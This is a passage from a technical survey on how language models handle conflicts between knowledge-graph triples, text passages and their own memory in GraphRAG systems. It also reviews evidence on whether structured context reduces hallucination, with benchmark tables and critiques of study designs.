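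When the text left out the answer, one of the three models sometimes answered from memory. Told only that Sheryl Crow likes long walks and keeps a vegetable garden, GPT-5.6 Luna gave her occupation as entertainment. It filled in the remembered occupation for 17.0 percent of the public figures, the age for 14.9 percent and the country for 6.8 percent. The other two models never did this. Of GPT-5.6 Luna's additions, 98.6 percent were true of the famous person, though the text didn't support them. Offering a bonus for specific answers raised the figure for occupations to 29.3 percent, and a one-sentence reminder that the person might only share a famous name cut it to zero.

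### When a triple contradicts a passage

When a hybrid system puts a triple and a passage in the same prompt, the two may disagree. In *Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called ConflictQA to test how models handle such conflicts. They took 802 single-hop and 430 multi-hop questions from WebQSP and CWQ and prepared true and false evidence as both triples and passages.

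Three people checked that the true triples supported the correct answers. The true passages were the introductions of Wikipedia pages about those answers, and GPT-4o added the needed fact if it was missing. To create the false evidence, GPT-4o proposed a plausible wrong answer and the software swapped it into the triple. GPT-4o then wrote an encyclopedia-style passage based on the false triple.

In the single-hop test, the prompt pairs true passages with false triples, or the reverse. It includes a warning that the two may conflict but doesn't indicate which is more reliable. A model can therefore do better than chance only by using its memory or detecting something odd in the evidence, so some failures are inevitable.

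F1 here compares lists of answers rather than words. If a model lists the true and the false answers together, half of its list is correct and it has found every correct answer, so it scores 0.67. These are the F1 scores, as percentages, for eight of the models on single-hop questions:

| Model | No conflict | False triples | False text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 86.01 | 21.85 | 76.24 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 84.72 | 46.83 | 63.10 |
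| Mistral Large | 84.91 | 53.65 | 61.50 |
| GPT-4o | 88.44 | 54.39 | 70.43 |
| GPT-5.1 | 90.17 | 46.74 | 68.45 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 90.42 | 43.60 | 66.64 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning mode | 84.18 | 54.63 | 62.73 |
| o3-mini | 90.06 | 51.00 | 66.66 |

All 12 models lost more points to false triples than to false text. Qwen3-8B lost 64 points to false triples and 10 to false text, while the difference for Mistral Large was only about 8 points.

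The exact-match scores help show how often a model was fully misled, meaning that it gave only false answers. GPT-5.1 gave exactly the right answers 32 percent of the time with false triples and 52 percent with false text. If the rest of its F1 came from listing true and false answers together, it did that about 22 percent of the time with false triples and 25 percent with false text. It then gave only false answers about 46 percent of the time with false triples and 23 percent with false text. These estimates are rough, because a model can also earn partial credit by finding some of several correct answers. They suggest that false triples were about twice as likely as false text to fully mislead GPT-5.1.

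### Multi-hop questions give a different result

Zhao and colleagues conclude that models rely more on triples than on text, and that this also holds for non-reasoning models on multi-hop questions. Their table doesn't support the second claim very well. On multi-hop questions, all three reasoning models and four of the nine non-reasoning models (GPT-4o, Mistral Large and both Llama models) lost a larger share of their F1 to false text than to false triples. GPT-4o, for example, lost 30 percent to false text and 22 percent to false triples.

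The multi-hop test works differently, which may explain some of the change. A model needs both sources to answer, and the false evidence is added to the true evidence instead of replacing part of it. The scores without a conflict also differ. GPT-4o scored 65.6 when the answer was in the text and 87.6 when it was in the triples, so its score had much less room to fall in the test with false triples. Still, a strong general preference for triples should have shown up in most of the models, and it didn't.

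### Order and step-by-step reasoning

Zhao and colleagues ran each case with the evidence in both orders and averaged the results, so order can't explain the main finding. Order did matter for some models, though. When the triples were false and the text was true, putting the text first raised Qwen3-8B's F1 by about 20 points and Open-Mistral-7B's by 10. It lowered DeepSeek-V3.2's by almost 8 points and changed o3-mini's by less than 1 point.

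Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised exact match on false triples for every model except o3-mini. With false text, it helped GPT-5.1 and some other strong models but made weaker ones such as Qwen3-8B worse. The models' written reasoning suggests this happened because they often favored the passage for being more detailed, whether or not it was right.

One example is a question about where the person who said "The sky is no longer the limit" died. The text attributes the quotation to Richard Nixon, and a triple correctly gives his place of death as New York City. A false passage about Los Angeles places his death there. GPT-4o listed both cities when asked for a direct answer. When asked to reason first, it rated the passage as more reliable because of its detail and answered only "Los Angeles".

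DeepSeek-V3.2's reasoning mode had a similar effect on single-hop scores. The reasoning mode scored 11 points higher than the ordinary mode when the triples were false, but 4 points lower when the text was false. Reasoning therefore seems to shift some of the model's reliance from triples to text, which helps only when the text is correct.

### A remedy that mostly redistributes the errors

Zhao and colleagues propose a two-stage prompt called XoT. In the first stage, the model lists every candidate answer and briefly explains each, without judging which is correct or naming the source. In the second, it compares the explanations and chooses an answer. With this prompt, GPT-4o answered the Nixon question correctly.

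In detailed results for six models on single-hop questions, XoT raised F1 for all six when the triples were false but lowered it for five when the text was false. Qwen3-8B gained 24 points with false triples and lost 21 with false text, so its average F1 over both kinds of conflict rose by less than 2 points. Its average exact-match score fell from 30 to 17 percent. This tradeoff would bring very little benefit to a system that can't identify which source is wrong.

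Results are better on multi-hop questions. GPT-4o's F1 rose from 51.0 to 61.0 with false triples and from 61.1 to 67.0 with false text, and three other models also improved in both cases. The two smallest models, Qwen3-8B and Open-Mistral-7B, again did worse with false text.

### Do models prefer structure, or just short statements?

The short, direct form of triples could explain the single-hop result more simply than a preference for graphs. A triple states the answer in a few words, with no surrounding text. The passages for one question average more than 300 tokens, and because each is about the answer rather than the subject of the question, the needed fact can be a minor detail. In the Nixon example, it is one clause in a 213-word description of a city. A model might follow a short, direct sentence just as readily as a triple.

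Another complication is that GPT-4o wrote the false passages from false triples, while the true passages came from Wikipedia. A long false passage may also contain other details that conflict with the model's memory, which could make the model more likely to reject the passage than a triple. The extra detail could instead make the passage more persuasive, as it did for GPT-4o. The test can't separate these effects.

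A fair test would compare a triple with a single sentence of about the same length. It would need several controls:

- The fact should concern a fictional person or company, so that memory can't settle the question.
- Each competing answer should appear equally often in the triple and in the sentence.
- Each form should come first half the time.
- Both should state the fact once and name the same kind of source, or none.

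A model with no preference would then choose the triple's answer half the time.

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, show why the last control is necessary. They gave 13 open models conflicting facts about fictional entities, with both versions written as tables to remove differences in style. The models preferred a fact with any named source to one without. They generally preferred governments to newspapers, and newspapers to individuals or social media users. Repeating a fact from a less credible source could reverse the preference. In a real GraphRAG prompt, a passage might name a newspaper as its source while a triple has no named source, or three passages might repeat what the graph states once. Either difference could change the answer even if the triple format itself has no effect.

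### The closest matched test favors text

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Format as a Prior*, came closer to this design. They began with 4,000 facts and three false alternatives to each, every one with its own supporting text. GPT-4o-mini converted the texts into triples, tables or infoboxes (the lists of basic facts beside Wikipedia articles). In a check of 5 percent of the conversions, 98.7 percent were accurate. To limit the effect of memory, the researchers asked each model about each fact 16 times without context and kept only the facts it never got right. They also randomized the order of the evidence.

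When a model chose between the structured version and the text, it chose the text more often, whatever the structured format. With closely matched content, ten models chose the structured version an average of 34 percent of the time for triples, 40 percent for tables and 24 percent for infoboxes. This preference for text over triples is the opposite of the single-hop result in ConflictQA.

Differences in answer format may explain part of the disagreement. Zhao and colleagues asked for answers alone, while Liu and colleagues accepted answers that discussed both claims and had GPT-4o-mini judge which side each answer took. If models explained themselves more in Liu's test, they may have leaned toward the more detailed source, as they did with step-by-step reasoning in ConflictQA. The texts were also written to support their claims, and converting them to triples removes most of that support.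 Nine of the ten models had at most 32 billion parameters, and the size of the tenth, GPT-4o-mini, is not public.

Models also chose triples more often when given 12 than when given 4. They chose them less often when Liu and colleagues replaced some of the brackets and separators with other characters, without changing the facts. This is a reason to check a graph's formatting before putting it in a prompt.

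Mixed formats also made models less likely to acknowledge the conflict. Only 3 to 24 percent of answers mentioned both claims when the two were in different formats, compared with 28 to 53 percent when both were in the same structured format. Writing the triples out as sentences might therefore help a hybrid system report disagreements instead of choosing one side without mentioning the other. Changing the model's internal attention to give both sides equal weight also led more answers to mention both claims, but the models' preferences stayed about the same.

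### When the graph contradicts the model's memory

So far the conflict has been between two sources in the prompt. Pham Van and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, tested graph facts against the model's own knowledge. Their benchmark, GRACE, keeps the question the same and changes only the triples. Take the question of who wrote *The Double Helix*, the 1968 book about the discovery of DNA's structure. There are four versions of its context:

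- The *right* context includes the triple that names James Watson.
- The *missing* context leaves that triple out.
- The *wrong* context names Vladimir Lenin instead.
- The *competing* context includes both names.

Since only the graph facts change, any difference in the answers must come from them. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, with its reasoning mode off, and Llama-3.1-8B were tested on 675 questions, first with no context and then with all four versions. Without context, Qwen was right on 43.4 percent of the questions and wrong on 44.6 percent.

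The models were instructed to consider both the context and their own knowledge, to treat neither as automatically authoritative, and to reply "INSUFFICIENT" if neither supported an answer. The table shows their responses to the questions they had answered correctly without context. Some of the percentages are derived from the others by subtraction.

| Context | Model | Correct | No answer | Wrong |
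|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing fact | Qwen | 66.2 | 31.4 | 2.4 |
| Missing fact | Llama | 68.3 | 26.0 | 5.7 |
| Wrong fact | Qwen | 8.2 | 19.4 | 72.4 |
| Wrong fact | Llama | 12.0 | 68.2 | 19.9 |

When given a wrong fact, both models almost stopped giving answers they had just gotten right. Qwen usually repeated the error, including the claim that Lenin wrote *The Double Helix*, while Llama usually declined to answer. The two models would score about the same if only correct answers were counted, but Qwen would mislead a user more than three times as often.

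The models failed to use some of their knowledge even when the graph was only missing a fact. They failed to give the right answer to about a third of the questions, although the graph didn't contradict them and the prompt let them use their memory. Some of this may be due to the prompt, which came from a multiple-choice version of the test and still referred to "options" that weren't there.

One correct answer is also weak evidence that a model knows a fact, because it could be a lucky guess. In a similar benchmark, *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware* (2026) tests each fact in three different ways and counts it as known only if the model gets all three right. Lucky guesses can't explain most of the loss in GRACE, though, because the models should then also have failed on most of these questions when the fact was only missing.

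### Is a false triple more persuasive than a false document?

GRACE has no text version, but Pham Van and Tran also ran their basic prompt on ClashEval, a set of questions with prose documents, many containing a planted error. They scored each system by the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so declining to answer counts as zero. When the information provided was false, Qwen scored −63.9 on GRACE's triples and −71.7 on ClashEval's documents. Llama scored −19.1 on the triples and −55.0 on the documents.

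So neither model was misled more often by triples than by documents, and Llama was misled much less often by triples. But the questions differ, and ClashEval's errors include slightly altered numbers and dates, which are harder to spot than a claim that Lenin wrote a book about DNA. The comparison is too loose to show that triples are safer, but it gives no sign that models are especially likely to accept false triples.

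Pham Van and Tran also tested complete retrieval systems, with Qwen answering multiple-choice questions. They planted a wrong answer in the graph for 226 questions that Qwen could answer on its own. Qwen chose the correct answer 54 percent of the time and the planted one 23 percent with plain retrieval, compared with 45 and 38 percent with Microsoft GraphRAG, and 23 and 46 percent with LightRAG. Both graph systems therefore gave a false fact more influence than plain retrieval did. Repetition may be one reason, since Microsoft GraphRAG can include the same claim in both an entity description and a community report, but the experiment didn't test this.

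### Why no fixed rule works everywhere

A developer might respond by telling the model to rely on its memory more. That helps when the graph is wrong and hurts when it is right, so the best policy depends on how often the graph is right. Pham Van and Tran turn this into a simple formula. If *f* is the share of questions with a right context, and the rest have a wrong one, a system's expected score is:

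*S*(*f*) = *f* × *S*right + (1 − *f*) × *S*wrong

*S*right is a system's average score with right contexts, and *S*wrong is its average score with wrong ones. If the system works the same way whatever *f* is, these two averages don't change, so plotting *S* against *f* gives a straight line.

With Qwen, the basic prompt, or plain reader, scores 70.5 with right contexts and −63.9 with wrong ones. Astute RAG, also using Qwen, first has the model write down what it remembers, and scores 40.1 and −8.4. If half the contexts are right, the plain reader's expected score is 0.5 × 70.5 + 0.5 × (−63.9) = 3.3. The table gives expected scores for other shares of right contexts.

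| Share of right contexts | Plain reader | Astute RAG |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −50.5 | −3.6 |
| 25% | −30.3 | 3.7 |
| 50% | 3.3 | 15.9 |
| 75% | 36.9 | 28.0 |
| 90% | 57.1 | 35.3 |

The lines cross at about 65 percent. Starting from memory is better below that share, and the plain reader is better above it. Someone who knew the share could pick the better system each time and never do worse than by always using one system. With more systems to choose from, the best available scores form a curve that bends upward, and each system touches it at one point, along one stretch, or not at all.

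A rule can use detailed evidence for each question and still be fixed in this sense. It doesn't account for the source's overall reliability, which a single question doesn't reveal. The formula also assumes that errors look the same in every collection. If one company's graph has obvious mistakes and another's has subtle ones, *S*wrong will differ between them.

Knowing the share of right contexts also helps a program decide whether to answer a particular question. If a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 50 percent. Suppose a program trained on data with 25 percent right contexts gives the graph's answer a 40 percent chance of being correct. At that share, it should decline to answer. But if 75 percent of contexts are right where the program is now used, the odds of a right context have risen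 from 1:3 to 3:1, a factor of 9. Multiplying the answer's odds by 9 raises them from 2:3 to 6:1, an 86 percent chance of being correct, so the program should answer.

### Why amplifying the context can backfire

Some methods change how the model picks its words. A language model gives each possible next token a probability. *Contrastive decoding* calculates these probabilities twice, with and without the context, and exaggerates the difference. One version, called CAD, gives each token this score:

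score = (1 + α) × log *p*with − α × log *p*without

α sets the strength of the effect. The GRACE test used α = 1, which means squaring a token's probability with the context and dividing the result by its probability without the context.

For example, one GRACE question asks which award John Steinbeck received, and a false triple in the context names the Alabama Hall of Fame. Suppose, using made-up percentages, that the model gives the Nobel Prize 80 percent and the Hall of Fame 20 percent without the triple, and 40 and 60 percent with it. The Nobel Prize then gets a score of 0.4² / 0.8 = 0.2, and the Hall of Fame gets 0.6² / 0.2 = 1.8. When these scores are scaled to add up to 100 percent, the wrong answer gets 90 percent, up from 60.

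AdaCAD adjusts α for each token using the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of probabilities. This divergence ranges from 0 if they are identical to about 0.69 if they have nothing in common. The idea is that a large difference means the context contains something new, so the model should rely on it more.

But the divergence is symmetric, so swapping the two sets of probabilities gives the same number. It measures how strongly the context and the memory disagree, not which is right. In the GRACE tests with wrong contexts, AdaCAD's average weight at the first token was 0.345 when Llama's memory was right and 0.343 when it was wrong.

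The table shows how Llama did when its memory was right and the context was wrong, in 267 cases.

| Llama's response (% of cases) | Plain reader | CAD | AdaCAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 12.0 | 11.2 | 12.7 |
| Declined to answer | 68.2 | 40.8 | 17.6 |
| Wrong answer | 19.9 | 47.9 | 69.7 |

Amplification barely changed the number of correct answers, but Llama gave wrong answers where it had previously declined. When the context was right, AdaCAD was correct 92.8 percent of the time on questions Llama already knew, compared with 81.1 percent for the plain reader.

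Pham Van and Tran attribute the wrong answers to the amplification, but the prompts also differed. The plain reader's prompt offers "INSUFFICIENT" as a reply, while CAD and AdaCAD ran with AdaCAD's own question-answering prompt. This difference could account for some of the shift from declining to answering. The strength of the amplification can't fully explain the wrong answers either, because AdaCAD gave more of them than CAD even though its weight is always lower. Running AdaCAD's prompt with α at zero would show how much the prompt contributed.

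Their other evidence is mixed. Among wrong contexts, AdaCAD did worst on those with the largest first-token weights, scoring −79.1 in the top third and −38.2 in the bottom third, but this pattern disappeared when they averaged the weight over all tokens. The argument about symmetry doesn't depend on that result, because a developer can't use a measure that ignores direction to decide which source to favor.

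### A dial between memory and context

*Parameters vs. Context* (2025) introduced CK-PLUG, which lets the user decide how much a model relies on the context and how much on its own memory. CK-PLUG detects possible conflicts between the two using *entropy*, a measure of how uncertain the model is about the next token. It adjusts a token only if the context makes the model less certain about it.

For a token with a possible conflict, the score is:

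α × log *p*without + (1 − α) × log( *p*with / *p*without )

Token scores depend only on the model's memory when α is 1, and only on the change caused by the context when α is 0. At 0.5, the two log *p*without terms cancel, leaving half of log *p*with, so the most likely token is the same as in ordinary generation.

On questions with altered passages, changing CK-PLUG's α setting greatly changed how often Llama-3-8B's answers matched its memory rather than the passage. Among answers that matched one or the other, 43.5 percent matched its memory without CK-PLUG, 9.9 percent with α at 0, and 71.9 percent with α at 1.

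CK-PLUG can also set α automatically by dividing the entropy with the context by the sum of the entropies with and without it. If the context raises the entropy from 1 bit to 3, α is 3/4 and the model relies more on its memory. Setting α this way raised Llama-3-8B's accuracy on HotpotQA from 43.1 to 46.7 percent, but most gains for other models and tasks were smaller.

However, a clear but false triple can make a model more confident, and CK-PLUG then does nothing. On GRACE, CK-PLUG's automatic version scored 53.3 with right contexts and −41.3 with wrong ones, compared with 55.7 and −19.1 for the plain reader. CK-PLUG used its own prompt, so this comparison has the same weakness as the one with AdaCAD.

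### Asking what the model knows before it answers

The models in GRACE often had the knowledge to identify a planted fact as wrong, but the ordinary prompt did not bring it out. In one sample of questions, Pham Van and Tran asked for notes on each triple instead of an answer. The notes marked the planted fact as wrong in 78 percent of cases and gave the right value in 37 percent.

Their system collects this knowledge first:

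1. The model reads the question and triples and writes short notes that confirm, contradict or add to the facts. It does this six times.
2. A small trained program estimates how likely each note is to be true. It considers how many of the six runs produced the note, since a guess is less likely to recur than something the model knows.
3. The model reads the triples and notes together and gives two answers, one from the supplied information and one from its own knowledge. Each note has a phrase such as "I am confident" or "I am not sure, but possibly".
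4. Another small program chooses an answer or declines, based on the user's estimate of how often the graph is right.

On the questions the models had answered correctly without context, this raised the share they still answered correctly when given wrong contexts from 8.2 to 67.0 percent for Qwen and from 12.0 to 32.2 percent for Llama. Most of the improvement came from the notes rather than the extra model calls. Without the notes, Qwen scored 23.6 overall on GRACE, about the same as the plain reader's 22.6, and with them it scored 45.3.

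Two simpler methods failed. Deleting the triples the model rejected worked no better than deleting the same number at random. Deleting a false triple also removed the question's relation from the prompt, so the model often declined to answer. Labeling each triple with the model's confidence lowered the scores, because the model also had little confidence in true facts it hadn't learned.

The full system beat the best fixed method by 21 points with Qwen and 4 with Llama when half the contexts were correct. The lead shrank toward zero as the share of correct contexts approached 100 percent. In these comparisons, the system received the exact share, which a real user would have to estimate. The system took 5.2 seconds per question with Qwen, while the plain reader took 0.07 seconds.

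The system did less well on other data. On ClashEval, where 89 percent of the documents contained errors, the system with Qwen tied with Astute RAG. With Llama, it scored −29.1, worse than the −9.5 of a method that ignored the documents. On questions about housing law, where Qwen's memory was wrong 60 percent of the time, the system scored 2.0 and the plain reader 11.4, so drawing out the model's knowledge made the answers worse.

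The same thing can happen with facts that change. On questions about organizations and their leaders, the system with Qwen scored 16 points lower than the plain reader when the graph was right, sometimes because it used an outdated memory instead of a current triple. For a question like who runs Amazon Web Services, where the model may have memorized the name of an earlier chief executive, it is safer to set the system to rely on the graph.

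## Does structured context reduce hallucination?

Giving a model relevant facts that it doesn't already know can greatly reduce false answers. There is much less evidence that those facts need to come from a graph. Most studies that find a reduction compare prompts containing a graph with prompts containing no context, so the same facts in ordinary sentences might have worked just as well. In one experiment that also tested the text as a control, the graph and the text both scored 100 percent. Extra context can also lead a model to guess when it should decline to answer, and models make mistakes even when the right triples are in the prompt.

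Survey papers often say that graphs help. *Can Knowledge Graphs Reduce Hallucinations in LLMs?* (2023) reviews methods of adding graph knowledge to language models and argues that precise, relevant outside knowledge helps a model recall what it needs. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025) goes further, arguing that ordinary retrieval often returns redundant or fragmented material and that the linked facts in a graph effectively fix this. But it also warns that graphs bring challenges similar to those of ordinary retrieval.

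### What should a graph be compared with?

Suppose a model with no context names the wrong founder for the company that distributed *La La Land*, then gets it right when the prompt contains the two triples. The triples prevented a false answer, but two plain sentences might have done so too. Comparing the triples with no context therefore measures the value of the facts. To measure the value of the structure, the triples must be compared with the same facts written as text. Comparing the graph with plain retrieval is most useful to a developer, but it tests the graph's search and structure together.

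Studies also differ in whether they count unsupported statements, false answers, or the two combined. Others measure only accuracy, which can rise because the model has stopped declining to answer, even if it gives as many false answers as before. Xiang and colleagues argue that an evaluation of GraphRAG should check whether the answer is faithful to the context the graph supplied.

### Graph facts compared with no facts

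*MultiHal* (Lavrinovics, Hose and colleagues, 2025) combines questions from seven hallucination benchmarks with Wikidata paths of up to two hops between the entities in each question and those in its reference answer. GPT-4o mini, which could see the answer, rated the paths from 1 to 5, and the researchers kept those rated 4 or 5, leaving 25,905 paths for 7,095 questions. Three models then answered the questions with and without a path. Because the researchers chose paths that lead to the answer, the test is close to one with a perfect retriever.

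With a path, the average score rose by between 0.12 and 0.36, depending on the model and language, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. But the score measures how similar the embeddings of the answer and the reference are, so it doesn't count either kind of hallucination. An answer with the wrong year can still score well. A correct answer can also score poorly if the reference repeats the question and the model gives only a name, which Lavrinovics and colleagues noticed in two of the benchmarks.

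The effect varied widely by subject. Gemini 2.0 Flash went from 0.32 to 0.71 on science and technology questions from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. On questions about Nobel Prizes, where it already scored 0.77, the paths made no difference. On medical questions based on PubMed articles, Gemini's score fell from 0.65 to 0.17, while GPT-4o mini's fell only from 0.71 to 0.69. The researchers suggest using a medical graph for such questions instead of Wikidata. Some of the drop may also come from the scoring, because the reference answers in that benchmark are long and the prompt asked for short ones.

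*Knowledge-Graph Grounding Helps LLMs Only for Out-of-Training Knowledge* (Mandarapu and Kunkunuru, 2026) tested four OpenAI models on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The study took its facts from PrimeKG, a public biomedical graph, and used a graph database from Samyama. Both researchers have Samyama addresses. A wrong choice is a false answer, but the test measures hallucination only partly, because the models couldn't decline to answer and the scoring ignored any unsupported statements they made along the way.

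In their first test, Mandarapu and Kunkunuru found that the graph made no measurable difference. GPT-4.1 nano, the weakest model, scored 71.3 percent alone and 72.7 percent with an agent that queried the graph. GPT-5.2, the strongest, scored 92.7 percent alone and 92.0 percent with the agent. The researchers then invented drugs and diseases that no model could have seen in training. Without the graph, the models chose correctly 21 to 23 percent of the time, roughly the rate of guessing among four options. With the graph, they were right at least 98.7 percent of the time. The researchers conclude that a graph helps only when the deciding fact was not in the model's training.

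The test with invented facts shows that a graph can supply missing knowledge. But it exaggerates how much the graph reduces hallucination, because a model that had to guess in the test might have declined to answer a real user.

The MedQA result is weaker evidence that the model already knew the graph's facts. GPT-4.1 nano got 29 percent of the questions wrong, so it had plenty of room to improve. It may have known the facts but failed to work out the diagnosis from the description of the patient. The graph may also have failed to return what the model needed. The paper says 82 percent of the agent's queries were correct, but elsewhere it defines that figure as the share of queries that returned any result, which might not include the deciding fact.

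Models can sometimes answer questions about facts newer than their training data. The researchers asked about 13 drugs that US regulators approved in 2026, after most of the models were trained. Without the graph, the models still matched about 84 percent of the drugs to the right condition, because drug names contain clues. For example, the ending "-penem" indicates a type of antibiotic. The clear exception was pivekimab sunirine, whose name has no such clue. It treats a rare blood cancer, which the models identified in only 1 of 12 attempts without the graph. Both methods that used the graph answered correctly.

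### What the hand-checked citations show

In *G-Retriever*, He, Tian and colleagues (2024) report one of the most direct counts of hallucination in a graph system. They used graphs of the objects in a picture and the relationships between them. The models had to answer a question and list the nodes and edges that supported the answer. The researchers checked 100 responses from both G-Retriever and a baseline by hand to see whether those nodes and edges existed in the graph.

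| | Baseline | G-Retriever |
|---|---|---|
| Cited nodes that exist | 31% | 77% |
| Cited edges that exist | 12% | 76% |
| Responses with no invented nodes or edges | 8% | 62% |

In one example, the question was which animal was in the bushes. The baseline answered "deer" and cited a "deer" node and three edges, all invented. G-Retriever correctly answered "elephant".

This count measures unsupported citations, not false answers, since a model can cite real edges and still draw the wrong conclusion. The baseline is also unusual because it received the graph only as an embedding, which compresses the whole graph into a list of numbers. G-Retriever received an embedding too, along with the relevant part of the graph as text. The experiment therefore shows that a model cites a graph more accurately when it also receives the relevant part as text, but not that a graph works better than a written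 description of the same picture. Even with the text, 38 percent of G-Retriever's responses cited something that wasn't in the graph, although the model was Llama 2 7B, which is now very old.

### Graph facts compared with the same facts as text

Mandarapu and Kunkunuru included a text control in a smaller experiment. They wrote 40 invented facts into source documents and asked 80 questions about them. Models scored 20 percent without the documents and 100 percent with the relevant document in the prompt. The graph system also scored 100 percent.

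The test was too easy to reveal a difference because neither version could do any better. In the graph version, a model extracted each fact into the graph once, and software looked up the answers to the other 40 questions without a language model reading the triples. This halved the number of model calls from 80 to 40, which lowers cost but does not show fewer hallucinations.

Short plain sentences can also reduce false statements. In *When Context Leads but Parametric Memory Follows in Large Language Models*, Tao, Hiatt and colleagues (2024) asked nine models to describe 200 subjects from Wikipedia. The prompts contained up to 50 single-fact sentences, such as "The Boeing 717 has two engines." Each carries about as much information as a triple, but the experiment used no graph.

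The researchers used software to identify statements in the responses that the supplied sentences didn't support. An automatic fact-checker then compared those statements with an outside source. As the context grew, a smaller share of the unsupported statements were false. But the share of all statements that were unsupported, averaged over the models, fell from 44 percent with 10 sentences in the prompt to 33 percent with 30, and was still 33 percent with 50. The prompt asked the models to use the information but didn't forbid them to add to it. Studies therefore need to specify whether they count unsupported statements or false ones.

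The best evidence here for triples is Dai and colleagues' comparison of them with Wikipedia passages, but it measured accuracy, not hallucination. A short list of sentences might have worked as well as the triples.

### Graph retrieval compared with plain retrieval

Questions that the documents can't answer test hallucination fairly directly, because the right response is to say that the information is missing. In Han and colleagues' tests on news articles, Microsoft GraphRAG's local mode handled fewer of these questions correctly than plain retrieval did, but the two scored the same when their prompts were equally long. The graph itself therefore seems to have had no effect on these questions. In Pham Van and Tran's tests with planted errors, however, both graph systems repeated the false fact more often than plain retrieval did.

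### When part of the evidence is missing

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) studied what models do when a search finds only part of the evidence. The study used ordinary text, but a model given an incomplete subgraph must also choose between declining and guessing.

A context is sufficient if it contains enough information for a definite, plausible answer, even if that answer is false. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" isn't sufficient to determine which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. If the text adds that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille, the country is almost certainly France. A graph that stored only the triple (Ali, lives in, Paris) would lose that clue.

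The researchers labeled 115 difficult pairs of questions and contexts by hand and found that 63 had sufficient context and 52 did not. The table shows the percentages of correct, declined and false responses for each group. A language model judged the responses by comparing them with reference answers, so these figures don't include unsupported statements in correct answers.

| Model | Sufficient: correct | Declined | False | Insufficient: correct | Declined | False |
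|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1 | 1.6 | 14.3 | 9.6 | 50.0 | 40.4 |
| GPT-4o | 82.5 | 4.8 | 12.7 | 23.1 | 61.5 | 15.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7 | 11.1 | 3.2 | 9.6 | 53.8 | 36.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 77.8 | 4.8 | 17.5 | 7.7 | 73.1 | 19.2 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.4 | 3.2 | 25.4 | 9.6 | 55.8 | 34.6 |

Every model gave more false answers when the context was insufficient, though the increase was small for GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the share of false answers rose from 3 to 37 percent. Each question is worth about two percentage points, so the smaller differences may be chance. These models are from 2024, and newer ones may be better at recognizing what is missing. In Wang and Song's 2026 test with short texts about people, two of the three models never filled in a missing fact from memory.

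When the context was insufficient, all five models declined more often than they gave false answers. On larger question sets, Joren and colleagues found the opposite. But Gemini 1.5 Pro labeled the contexts in those sets, and it labeled 55 percent of those from MuSiQue insufficient, even though the answerable version of MuSiQue supplies the evidence for every question. It may have applied the definition too strictly, which could partly explain why the tested models answered 35 to 62 percent of the supposedly insufficient cases correctly. Lucky guesses and facts learned in training could also have contributed.

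Adding context can also make models less willing to decline. In one comparison, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84 percent of questions without retrieval and 52 percent with it. Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 100 percent to 19 percent, while GPT-4o barely changed. A fall is desirable if the context lets the model answer correctly, so these figures need to be read alongside the number of false answers. Mistral 7B's results on 500 MuSiQue questions show both:

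| Mistral 7B's response | Without retrieval | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 6.6% | 28.8% |
| Declined | 29.8% | 11.8% |
| False | 63.6% | 59.4% |

Retrieval more than quadrupled the share of correct answers but reduced false answers by only 4 points. Most of the gain in correct answers was matched by a drop in refusals. If a study reported only accuracy, readers could easily mistake this gain for a large reduction in hallucination.

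Training the model to decline didn't work well. The researchers changed a fifth of the answers in its training data to "I don't know", but on MuSiQue the trained model declined at most 2.2 percent of the time and gave false answers about 75 percent of the time. A separate program that decides whether to use the model's answer worked better. It uses the model's confidence and a rating of whether the context is sufficient, and it raised the share of correct answers among those given by 2 to 10 percent. A graph system could use a similar signal. In LineageRAG, for example, an evidence demand that has no quotation shows that evidence is missing.

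### Errors with the right triples in the prompt

Models also make mistakes when no facts are missing. The simplest test is to have a model restate a few triples in prose, with no question to answer and no search. In *An Empirical Study of Recent Large Language Models* (2026), two of the researchers checked by hand the texts that models wrote from 110 small graphs of one to seven triples. They found unsupported additions, misspelled or altered names and values, and wrong or reversed relations. T5-large, an older model, also left out at least one triple in 11 of its 110 texts. Newer models that worked from a prompt were clearly better at avoiding contradictions and altered names.

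Answering questions adds more opportunities for error. *Detecting Hallucinations for Large Language Model-based Knowledge Graph Reasoning* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined answers from ToG and two other systems that give a model triples from an existing graph. Two people labeled each response, and a third settled disagreements. They counted a response as a hallucination if any statement in it contradicted the facts or the retrieved triples, or wasn't supported by them. By that definition, 29.65 percent of responses were hallucinations. This figure combines false and unsupported statements, and without a comparison to models given text instead of triples, it can't show whether the graph raised or lowered the rate.

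One of their examples is a question about a business conference sponsored by PLS Inc. The retrieved triples listed MarketMakers as a PLS Inc event and gave its type as "business conference". That type settled the answer, but the model relied on an event's name instead. It chose Dealmakers Expo, another PLS Inc event, and explained that it sounded focused on business.

### Two measurements inside the model

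Li, Han and colleagues (2025), a different team from the developers of G³RAG, looked for the cause of such errors inside the model in *Detecting Hallucinations in Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Attention Patterns and Semantic Alignment*. They tested Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B on one-hop questions about films from the MetaQA dataset. They gave the models 20 triples per question, always including those that contain the answer. A typical triple is (Conspiracy, release_year, 2001).

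Software counted an answer as a hallucination if it didn't match the reference exactly and its F1 was below 0.3. This counts wrong answers without checking whether the triples support them. Detectors that did no better than chance had a precision of about 13 percent for Llama and 6 percent for Qwen, which suggests the models got roughly those shares of the questions wrong.

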